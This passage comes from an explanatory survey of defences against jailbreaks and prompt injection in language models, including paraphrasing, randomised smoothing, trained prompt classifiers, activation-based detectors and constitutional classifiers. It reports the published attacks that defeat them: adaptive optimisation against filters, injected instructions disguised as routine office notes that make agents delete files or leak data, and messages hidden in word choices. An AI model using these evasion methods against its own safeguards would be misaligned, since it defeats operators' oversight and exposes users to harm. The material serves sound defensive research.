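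The defence stopped far fewer attacks than paraphrasing did, and it weakened Vicuna's refusals. When harmful requests had no adversarial suffix, Vicuna complied with 11% of them, up from 6% without the defence. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to refuse requests in their normal tokenisation and was less reliable with unfamiliar splits. They propose also using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning. Answer quality fell too, with Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval dropping from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

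They also tried an adaptive attack whose string consisted of separate characters, so dropout had no merges to skip. It did no better than the original suffix, with success rates of 11% on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco. But they optimised the string with dropout switched off, so the result is weak evidence that retokenisation withstands adaptive attacks. A stronger attacker would optimise over many random tokenisations at once, as EOT does with random image transformations.

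### Random typing errors and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that adversarial suffixes are fragile even at the level of characters. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut its success rate below 1%. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or replacing one continuous stretch.
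2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge, which may be a simple text check or another model, label each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. Take the majority label and return one of the answers that carry it.

The defence alters the whole prompt because the defender does not know whether it contains a suffix or where the suffix begins. A single altered copy might leave the important characters intact, so voting across several copies makes the outcome depend less on luck.

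Robey and colleagues give a formula for how often this works. They assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change and succeeds otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. Then

P(attack blocked) = sum, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N, of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

This is the chance that at least half of the N copies fail.

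If half of a 200-character prompt is suffix and the defence replaces 10% of the prompt, an average of ten of the 20 replaced characters are in the suffix. If changing five suffix characters is enough to break the attack (k = 5), more than 99% of copies break it, and the vote almost never goes wrong. If k is 12, only about a quarter of copies break it. A vote among nine copies then blocks the attack less than 5% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely.

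The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the attack. That assumption suits suffixes, but a made-up story that persuades a model to comply is still readable with a tenth of its letters wrong. For such an attack, k may be so large that the defence would have to make the whole prompt unreadable. However, Robey and colleagues report that the defence lowers the success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, and resists an adaptive version of GCG, with a modest loss of quality on harmless tasks.

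If the judge can reliably recognise harmful answers, the operator could withhold them without holding a vote. A cruder judge that only checks whether the model refused can't be used this way, because the operator would also withhold answers to harmless prompts.

### Voting over rewrites that keep the meaning

Random typing errors also damage harmless prompts. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept the vote but replaced the errors with seven kinds of rewriting. The protected model itself corrects the spelling, puts the verbs into the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates the prompt into French, summarises it, paraphrases it or lays it out as a formatted document. It then answers each rewritten copy. GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer is a refusal, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the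 majority.

Each rewrite suits different prompts. Correcting the spelling changes most of a gibberish suffix but hardly touches a well-written jailbreak. Summarising changes far more but is more likely to lose details that a harmless user cares about. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. They rewarded it when the model refused a jailbreak or answered a harmless prompt correctly. They report that, on three language models, this balanced robustness and quality better than earlier defences did.

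Their examples also show that a rewriter does not always discard gibberish. In one, the summary of a GCG prompt removed the exact suffix but turned some of its stray words into extra requirements, including a request for humour.

Back-translation is a related idea. In its simplest form, the system translates a prompt into another language and back, which amounts to paraphrasing it. A version designed for jailbreaks works backwards from the answer:

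1. The protected model answers the prompt, and the system holds the answer back.
2. A second model reads only that answer and infers what request it responds to.
3. The protected model receives the inferred request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too.

The attacker's wording never reaches the last step directly. An answer that explains how to commit fraud suggests a question about fraud, whatever story the attacker told to get it. But if the answer is written as a story, the second model may infer an innocent request for fiction.

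### Making the paraphraser repeat the attack

A paraphraser is a language model, so it is also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) lists this vulnerability and the added computation among the drawbacks of defences that rely on an extra model.

An attacker who knows the paraphraser can split the attack into two searches. The attacker first ignores the defence and finds a text that makes the protected model misbehave, then looks for an input that makes the paraphraser output that text. Neither search needs a gradient through both models at once.

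Jain and colleagues checked that the second search is feasible. They ran the GCG optimiser on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, used as a paraphraser with known parameters, and found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They reported only this single demonstration, without a success rate, and expected the attack to be harder when the paraphraser is hidden.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested the idea in full on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or banking software. The attacker controls some text that a tool returns, such as a product review, and puts an instruction in it. In half of the 100 test cases, the instruction was to do something directly harmful, such as making a payment, and in the other half, to steal the user's data.

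Their attack on paraphrasing follows the same two stages. It finds a string that makes the agent act on the planted instruction, then adds a second string that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first one together with the instruction. These are the success rates:

| Agent's model | Planted instruction alone, no defence | With a string optimised without the paraphraser, then paraphrased | With strings optimised against the paraphraser |
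|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 54% |

The middle column fits Jain and colleagues' results. Paraphrasing cancelled the effect of the ordinary string, and the success rate returned to roughly that of the instruction alone. But with Vicuna, more than half of the attacks still worked. Without its suffix, a jailbreak is a harmful request that a well-trained model refuses, but a prompt injection may be only an instruction to send an email or make a payment, which would be acceptable if it came from the user.

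Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences and bypassed each one with a success rate above 50%. Their setup favoured the attacker, who knew all the parameters, and the paraphraser was the same small model that ran the agent. They also tested each defence alone. In the same experiments, a perplexity filter caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings, so placing one before the paraphraser might have stopped many of these attacks, though the attacker would then have had a reason to look for more fluent strings.

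### Injected instructions in plain language

An attack that works through its meaning doesn't need the two-stage search. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Google DeepMind ran on its own models. In the scenario for testing defences, a user asks Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarise a meeting invitation. The attacker wrote the invitation and included an instruction to copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into the calendar entry.

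They used three automated attacks. TAP used a second language model to refine its text, guided only by Gemini's replies. An attack they call actor-critic worked similarly but also used the probability Gemini gave to the action the attacker wanted. Beam search appended random tokens to an instruction and kept those that raised this probability, producing gibberish much like a GCG suffix.

For the static test, Shi and colleagues optimised the attacks on the undefended model and then switched on the defence. For the adaptive test, they ran the same attacks with the defence already in place. The table gives the success rate of the best text each attack found:

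| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing, static | Paraphrasing, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Actor-critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

Paraphrasing stopped most of the gibberish attacks but was less effective against those written in plain language. The actor-critic attack still worked about half the time in the static test, and paraphrasing barely affected adaptive TAP. With the paraphraser in place, TAP found its best text after 1,080 queries to Gemini, without access to either model's parameters. An attacker who can make that many queries has no reason to attempt Zhan and colleagues' more difficult method.

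Surprisingly, the other two attacks did worse when adapted. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence made the feedback too noisy to guide the search, as obfuscated gradients do on images, without making the model robust. An attacker can always use the static version instead, so the fair figure for the actor-critic attack is the static 53.0%, not the adapted 31.2%.

Paraphrasing had worked much better in earlier static tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used emails instead of calendar entries. It cut the success rate of the actor-critic attack from 97.6% to 1%, of beam search from 84.4% to zero, and of TAP from 82.4% to 40%. Both the model and the scenario changed between the two sets of tests, so it is unclear which made the difference. Paraphrasing had already done less well in a static test of chatbots by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), where it lowered the average success rate of their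 jailbreak only from 52% to 39%, and retokenisation did not lower it at all.

Shi and colleagues saw no loss of quality when they paraphrased ordinary emails before Gemini summarised them. The average quality score was 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without. This result is compatible with the 10% to 15% loss that Jain and colleagues measured, because the two teams paraphrased different things. A reworded email can still be summarised well, but a paraphrased instruction may lose a detail that the user wanted followed. Shi and colleagues also expect a larger loss on complicated prompts, which their data may not have included.

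Paraphrasing also makes the user wait longer, because the main model can't start until the paraphraser has finished. A filter can run at the same time as the main model, and the operator can discard the answer if the filter flags the prompt.

Shi and colleagues tested another rewriting defence called spotlighting, which inserts special tokens into text from outside sources and tells the model not to follow instructions found between them. Their version inserts a token every eight characters. They concluded that it works mainly by breaking up the normal tokens of the injected text, much as retokenisation does. With spotlighting, static attacks on Gemini 2.0 had success rates of 18.0% for actor-critic and 13.0% for beam search. Adaptive versions raised these rates to 82.4% and 64.8%, and TAP reached 82.2%. Spotlighting also roughly doubles the number of tokens in the text it protects. Shi and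 colleagues doubt that it would work in languages such as Chinese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

Adding a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, was much simpler than either and worked better. Adaptive TAP succeeded against it only 10.8% of the time. However, the warning would interfere whenever a user wants the model to share such information with someone they trust.

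### Can a rewriter drop the pretext and keep the request?

A jailbreak can rely on a pretext, such as a claim that the user is a safety inspector or that the request is for a novel. The pretext depends on its meaning more than on its exact words, so a faithful paraphrase preserves it. A looser paraphrase might remove the pretext, but it might also remove information that honest users need.

Ji and colleagues suggest that summarising can avoid this dilemma, because a summary may leave out the fictional setting that misleads the model. Their own example shows how hard that is. The original prompt describes a character in an invented world who has to commit mail fraud, and asks for the steps. The summary is two sentences shorter, but it still presents the request as part of a story and keeps the instruction to begin the answer by agreeing. An accurate summary would keep these details, because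 they all affect what the prompt asks for.

One example is not conclusive, and summaries presumably do remove some pretexts, since the defence as a whole performed well against PAIR. But a rule to drop every fictional setting would also remove the story from a novelist's question about how a character might discover a fraud, leaving the model with what looks like a bare question about crime. To treat the novelist and the attacker differently, a rewriter must judge whether the story is genuine. Ji and colleagues' network makes a similar judgement when it chooses between light and heavy rewriting, and it can rewrite too lightly or too heavily.

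Retrieved documents are meant to supply information, not instructions, so a rewriter could replace each command in them with a statement that the document contains a command. But the rewriter would have to read the attacker's text to do so, and it might follow the commands itself. Shi and colleagues point out the same weakness in classifiers that read retrieved text.

A newer experiment shows that even a specific string of tokens can survive a good paraphrase if it looks meaningful. The MemPoison attack by Wang and colleagues ties its false memory to a trigger phrase, which makes the agent recall it later. The trigger resembles a name and forms part of a coherent sentence. Wang and colleagues paraphrased both the candidate memories and the users' later questions, using four different language models in turn:

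| Attack | Success after paraphrasing | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger, simply attached to the false memory | 0% to 4% | 77% to 82% |
| AgentPoison | 0% | 76% to 84% |
| MemPoison | 77% to 89% | 76% to 82% |

Paraphrasers tend to keep names, since changing the name of a person or place changes what a sentence means. A rewriter could defeat this attack by altering unfamiliar names, but the agent would then also lose the names of the user's doctor and employer. The defence reduced the agent's accuracy even without that change. In a test without the defence, the agent answered 96% of ordinary questions correctly using the same model.

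Paraphrasers provide some of their protection by refusing to restate harmful requests, as ChatGPT did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Shi and colleagues describe this as an extra layer of filtering, because the protected model never receives the original text. As with other filters, a paraphraser that is stricter than the model it protects will also refuse prompts that the model could safely have answered.

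## Trained classifiers that screen prompts

A perplexity filter passes any harmful request written in plain English. Prompt classifiers can catch fluent attacks because they learn to recognise harmful or manipulative prompts by their content. However, they are neural networks, so an attacker can search for prompts that they misjudge.

### From labelled prompts to a score

Training starts from a collection of prompts with labels: y = 1 for a prompt the filter should block and y = 0 for a harmless one. The classifier outputs a probability p that a prompt should be blocked, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce

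loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

averaged over the collection. If the classifier gives a harmful prompt a p of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the same prompt 0.1, the loss is 2.3, so training concentrates on confident mistakes. Most developers start from a language model that can already read and only fine-tune it for this task.

A classifier's training examples largely determine what it learns. Nasr and colleagues describe a common method in which developers fine-tune BERT, a small language model for reading text, on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, so the classifier learns what past attacks look like. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers instead wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to forbid and allow, and used it to guide the generation of synthetic training data. They also added large pools of harmless text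 to reduce false positives. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

A general-purpose language model can also score prompts without any extra training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask one to grade a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 9, then read the probabilities it gives to the ten digits instead of the digit it would write. If it puts half the probability on 6 and half on 8, the grade is 7. They also ask how harmless the prompt is, and combine the two grades:

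s = ½ · s₊ + ½ · (9 − s₋)

A prompt with a harmfulness grade of 7 and a harmlessness grade of 1 scores 7.5.

### A million prompts a day

Raising the threshold lets more attacks through and blocks fewer harmless prompts. Take a service that receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. The rates in this table are invented, but the trade-off is typical:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Attacks missed per day | Harmless prompts blocked per day |
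|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 2% | 20 | 19,980 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 |

A false positive rate of 1% means nearly 10,000 wrongly blocked prompts a day. At the medium threshold, fewer than one in eleven blocked prompts is an attack. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts in a day has about an 18% chance of having at least one blocked.

Zhang and colleagues ask the defender to minimise the sum of the attack success rate and the false positive rate, which treats a percentage point of either as equally bad. In the example, though, one more point of attack success lets through ten more attacks a day, while one more point of false positives wrongly flags 9,990 more harmless prompts. An operator would normally weight the two rates by how common each type of prompt is and how much harm each mistake does.

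Anthropic's classifiers show what refusal rate a large service can tolerate. The 2025 version refused 0.38% of production traffic, and a version from January 2026 flagged 0.05%. Some of the refused or flagged prompts were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rates are slightly lower.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues found that most successful attacks on language-model defences follow the same loop:

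1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or whatever produces them, and repeat.

GCG follows this loop, using gradients to propose token swaps. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the candidates. It makes five attempts per session, receives the system's reply and a score after each, and runs 32 sessions for each case. Training updates its parameters so that it writes more text like its best attempts. Against one defence, this attacker made almost no progress at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

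The evolutionary version keeps a pool of earlier attempts. At each step it shows some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asks for eight new variations. The pool has separate places for texts of different lengths and styles, so that variations on one early success don't replace all the others. People can also carry out the loop by hand, as participants in a public competition did to get injected instructions past the detectors.

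The scoring step has to show partial progress, because an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed can do little better than guess. The evolutionary attack therefore uses another language model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10. When the target has a filter, the attacker also receives the filter's confidence. Suppose the filter blocks anything above 0.5, and three versions of a text score 0.98, 0.91 and 0.60. The filter blocks all three, but the attacker can see which changes are helping.

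An automated attacker may also learn to fool the scorer instead of the target. In one case, it earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Four filters against injected instructions

They used the evolutionary attack on four filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor. Each filter guarded an AI agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which the attacker controls some of the text that the agent reads. The attack could make up to 800 queries per case. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the fourth column:

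| Filter | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini agent | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced even the static attack's success rate. PIGuard stopped the static attack completely, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 71% of the time, a weakness that a static test would have missed.

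Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from a strict threshold, since PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. An agent may read many pieces of text during one task, and a single false alarm can ruin the task. With a false positive rate of 1% per text, an agent that reads 15 texts has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

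The rates for GPT-5 Mini are mostly lower because that model resists injected instructions better on its own. The attack appears to do better with Protect AI than with no filter, possibly because the researchers left out tasks in which the detector mistook the attacker's target secret for an attack and removed it.

The filters did slow the attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack needed 13 queries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one, but even 46 is a small number for an automated attacker.

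### Instructions that look normal out of context

Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and no command to ignore the user. One that passed Protect AI's detector looked like any of the many notes about company policy that real offices produce, and described deleting a certain file as a routine part of rescheduling a meeting.

The note is malicious because an outsider wrote it and the user never asked for the deletion. A classifier given only the text can't use either fact. Training it to flag every note that describes a required step would make it flag genuine instructions from colleagues too. Nasr and colleagues therefore conclude that the detectors can't catch such texts without a large rise in false positives.

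### Why stacked filters do not multiply their protection

Multiplying the miss rates of several filters doesn't predict how often an adaptive attacker will get past all of them. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of randomly drawn attacks get past all three. But an adaptive attacker chooses inputs by how well they get through.

Let filter i give a text the score Dᵢ(x) and block it at the threshold τᵢ. The attacker can keep track of

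M(x) = largest of D₁(x) − τ₁, D₂(x) − τ₂, D₃(x) − τ₃

A text passes every filter when M(x) is below zero. Suppose a candidate scores 0.30 above the first filter's threshold, 0.05 above the second's and 0.10 below the third's. M is the largest of these margins, 0.30, so the attacker reworks the text until the first filter's score falls, then works on whichever filter's score is now furthest above its threshold. The combined loss that defeated image detectors uses the same idea, and the loop of proposing and scoring candidates doesn't have to change.

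Filters trained on similar collections of known attacks are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. If all three filters miss the same 10% of attacks, the stack misses that 10% too. The ordinary-looking office note may pass all of them for the same reason.

False positives accumulate when filters are stacked. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless prompts can together block up to 3%. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who do not adapt. Stacking can also lengthen an attacker's search by leaving fewer texts that work, but that gain has to be measured with an adaptive attack, not calculated by multiplying the filters' miss rates.

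### A detector that needed two signals

Some filters read a model's inner activations instead of the prompt's words. One of these, JBShield, measures a "toxic" signal that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and a "jailbreak" signal that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It blocks a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. The original paper reported a 0% success rate for GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B.

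Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noted that an attacker can evade JBShield by suppressing either of its two signals, whereas in a stack where any filter can block, the attacker must get past every filter. They ran GCG with white-box access and added two terms to its loss, one to suppress the activation pattern associated with refusals and one to lower the toxic signal. The jailbreak signal stayed high, but it could not trigger the filter alone.

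This attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. It succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against a second version of JBShield, which corrects the model's activations instead of just blocking the prompt. Recalibrating the thresholds on different amounts of data did not stop the attack.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures how strongly the refusal pattern appears at several layers and token positions, giving 15 numbers for each prompt. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to calculate how far these numbers are from the normal range for harmless prompts and for plainly harmful ones. This distance accounts for how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together. An attacker has to weaken the refusal pattern enough for the jailbreak to work while keeping all 15 numbers normal, and these aims conflict.

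Their best white-box attack on the new detector succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This result is better evidence than a static test, but the same two people designed the defence and the attack. Other researchers had bypassed detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations, so an independent attack on this one would be informative.

### Tests in which the filters did well

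Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that research has exaggerated the danger of jailbreaks by testing them on models without filters. They ran ten published attacks against seven language models and checked whether six filters would have caught the prompts or the replies. Nearly every attack triggered at least one filter.

They also measured the filters on 417 harmful requests without a jailbreak and 417 harmless prompts on the same sensitive topics:

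| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

The version of PromptGuard in this test blocked everything, so its detection of nearly all jailbreaks means little. The main finding therefore rests on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was asked to judge the text. It let through at most about 9% of any attack's prompts. Llama Guard, Meta's content filter, let through between none and 48%, depending on the attack, and did worst against attacks such as one that disguised the request as a programming task.

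A false positive rate of 14% would be much too high for general traffic, but these harmless prompts were unusually difficult, including one about the history of bomb technology. Cost is another obstacle. At about $0.0096 per check, screening a million prompts a day with o3 would cost $9,600 a day.

Xin and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the filters. The attack called "Adaptive" adapts to the language model instead. Their result is encouraging for defence against people who copy published jailbreaks, but they say that most of the attacks were not designed to evade filters.

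Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences. They started with 19 existing attacks and 15 defences, including prompt filters, rewriting defences and reply filters. For each harmful goal, they counted an attack as successful if any try worked within a fixed budget, which they set between 5 and 80 queries. This is a stricter test of a defence than averaging over tries. They then chose five strong attacks and tried them against the defences. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of answer quality.

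This result supports using several layers against existing attacks. Luo and Han chose attacks for their success against undefended models and did not design new ones for each combination, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about stacked filters.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps learning after deployment. It compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks, and then with summaries of attack methods that it collects from new research papers. If a separate check of the model's reply catches an attack that the prompt check missed, the system adds the prompt to its library.

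The system detected 93.1% of attack prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an open chat model, from the prompt alone and 93.9% overall, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. It caught every prompt built from two well-known templates, but only 70% to 77% of the new prompts written by PAIR. When the prompt check started with no knowledge, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after it had seen an average of 90 attacks.

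Chang and colleagues call the system adaptive because the defence changes, but these evaluations used known attacks rather than attacks designed to evade it. The feedback also depends on the reply check catching what the prompt check missed, so an attack that gets past both adds nothing to the library.

In October 2026, *Red-TTT* by Hu, Li and colleagues reported that training the attacking model during each attack raised its average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% when there was no input filter. It also reported that the trained model kept an advantage when a filter was active during training.

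### Constitutional classifiers under human attack

Anthropic has the best evidence that a trained filter can withstand people trying to beat it. Its 2025 system protects against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier screens the prompt, and another screens the reply as the model generates it and can stop generation partway.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the earlier classifier system. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. Two attacks of this general type also made the model less accurate, cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the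 other. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which continues reading after the prompt and judges the reply together with it. They paid people to attack each design using eight weapons-related questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that answered more than five of the eight in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model:

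| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The exchange classifier's rate is uncertain because it is based on so few successes. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about 21% of the time by chance. The two-stage system had a rate similar to the exchange classifier's over many more queries, which makes a real improvement more likely, although the payment rules and questions had changed by then. Four attacks on the older system answered all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours.

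The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair. In the two-stage design, a smaller classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. This system uses less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It refuses only if both stages flag the traffic, so an attacker needs to fool just one, as with JBShield. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the small classifier's threshold so low that it flags the vast majority of attacks in their internal data. It also flags many harmless prompts, but the larger classifier lets most of them through.

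The latest design in the paper replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses the activations that the protected model computes anyway:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w and b are learned parameters, and σ converts the result to a probability. During training, they averaged the probe's raw scores over a window of neighbouring tokens so that one odd token could not mark a whole conversation as harmful. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. They found that the two detect partly different signals, so the combination is stronger than either alone.

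This system uses less than one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, human attackers found no single method that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

These tests were adaptive, since people attacked the finished system and could change their approach after each failure. They were also black-box, and Anthropic ran them on its own product. Such tests can miss attacks that work. No participant in the paid programme for the two-stage design found an attack that got the model to answer every question fully, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

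Several factors probably explain why these results differ from those of Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic's classifiers screen for a narrow range of subjects, and the attacker needs long, detailed answers, which give the classifier more text to judge. An attacker who injects instructions into text that an agent reads may need the agent to take only one ordinary-looking action. Nasr and colleagues also let their attacker see the filter's confidence scores, which a real service can hide.

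### A filter that is weaker than its model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no prompt filter much faster than the model can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can create quickly but which takes a set amount of time to solve. Their version asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, one after another. Someone who knows them can take a shortcut.

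For a toy example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77. The creator knows the primes and calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The creator can then reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modulo 60 to get 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else has to square ten times to get the same answer. With large primes and a large t, the difference can be hours of work.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary prompt. A language model writes text by choosing randomly between likely words. When two words are equally likely, the choice is a coin flip, so the chosen word records one bit. The attacker replaces the coin flips with the bits of the hidden message. Those bits look random to anyone who can't solve the puzzle in time, so the prompt looks like a harmless one from the same source.

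Ball and colleagues then construct a language model that recovers the bits from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message, and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also needs a model built to decode these messages, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. The result shows that no filtering method can work for every possible model, but not that the filters for today's models must fail.

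They justify the speed assumption by asking why anyone would use an untrusted model if the filter were just as capable. In practice, for a few dangerous subjects, a company might accept a filter that needs a lot of computation. Further theorems cover models that share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key that the attacker can use. These attacks get past even filters more powerful than the model, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. Another theorem extends the argument to filters that edit prompts, provided the hidden message survives the edits, as some text watermarks do.

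Cunningham and colleagues encountered a much milder version of the problem when attackers hid questions in prompts so that the classifier missed them but the protected model could reassemble them. Checking the reply helped, because the model's answer often revealed the question. A probe has a similar advantage because it uses activations from a model that has already decoded the prompt, so the theorem about fast external prompt filters does not cover it.

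### Censoring text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a different argument, which applies even to filters with unlimited computing power. The filter has to detect whether a model's reply has a forbidden meaning, but the user may know a code that the filter lacks.

Suppose the filter allows text A and forbids text B. A user and a model could share a reversible code in which A stands for B. The user who receives A could then recover B, so a filter that forbids every encoded version of B must also forbid A. Such a code exists for any allowed text, so if the user might know it, the filter must either forbid everything or allow everything.

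This proof covers replies, not prompts. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code accurately, and that the filter must treat a coded text as equivalent to the original. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with access to a code interpreter makes fewer. The attacker also has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads the prompt may be able to detect that explanation.

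But the explanation could be a computer program. Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program does. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to prompts of limited length on real computers, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. A filter could block every program it can't analyse, but it would then block many programmers with legitimate questions.

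Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack in which no single reply is forbidden. An attacker who knows how a piece of ransomware fits together could ask for its components in separate conversations, since each component has legitimate uses. A filter that judges one conversation at a time would have to block ordinary programming help to prevent this. They therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

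## Attacking an image system that can only be queried

The attacks that broke JPEG compression, random resizing and diffusion purification used the classifier's gradient, which an attacker can't compute without the classifier's parameters. An online image service keeps those parameters secret and returns only a label, sometimes with scores, for each picture a user uploads. Adversarial images still exist, but the attacker needs another way to find them.

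### What one answer reveals

If the service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the score. Let F(x) be the score of one class, h a small number, and eᵢ a change to pixel value i alone. Then

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Suppose h is 0.01, and the score for "dog" is 0.702 with the pixel brightened by h and 0.698 with it darkened by h. The estimated slope is (0.702 - 0.698) / 0.02 = 0.2.

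*ZOO* (2017) attacked classifiers this way without a surrogate model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reports that ZOO succeeded more often than an earlier surrogate attack because scores carry more information than labels. But estimating the slope for each pixel value takes two queries, and a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a full gradient would take 301,056 queries. ZOO therefore estimates only a few slopes before each update to the image.

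Later attacks save queries by changing every pixel at once, in a random direction u:

g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

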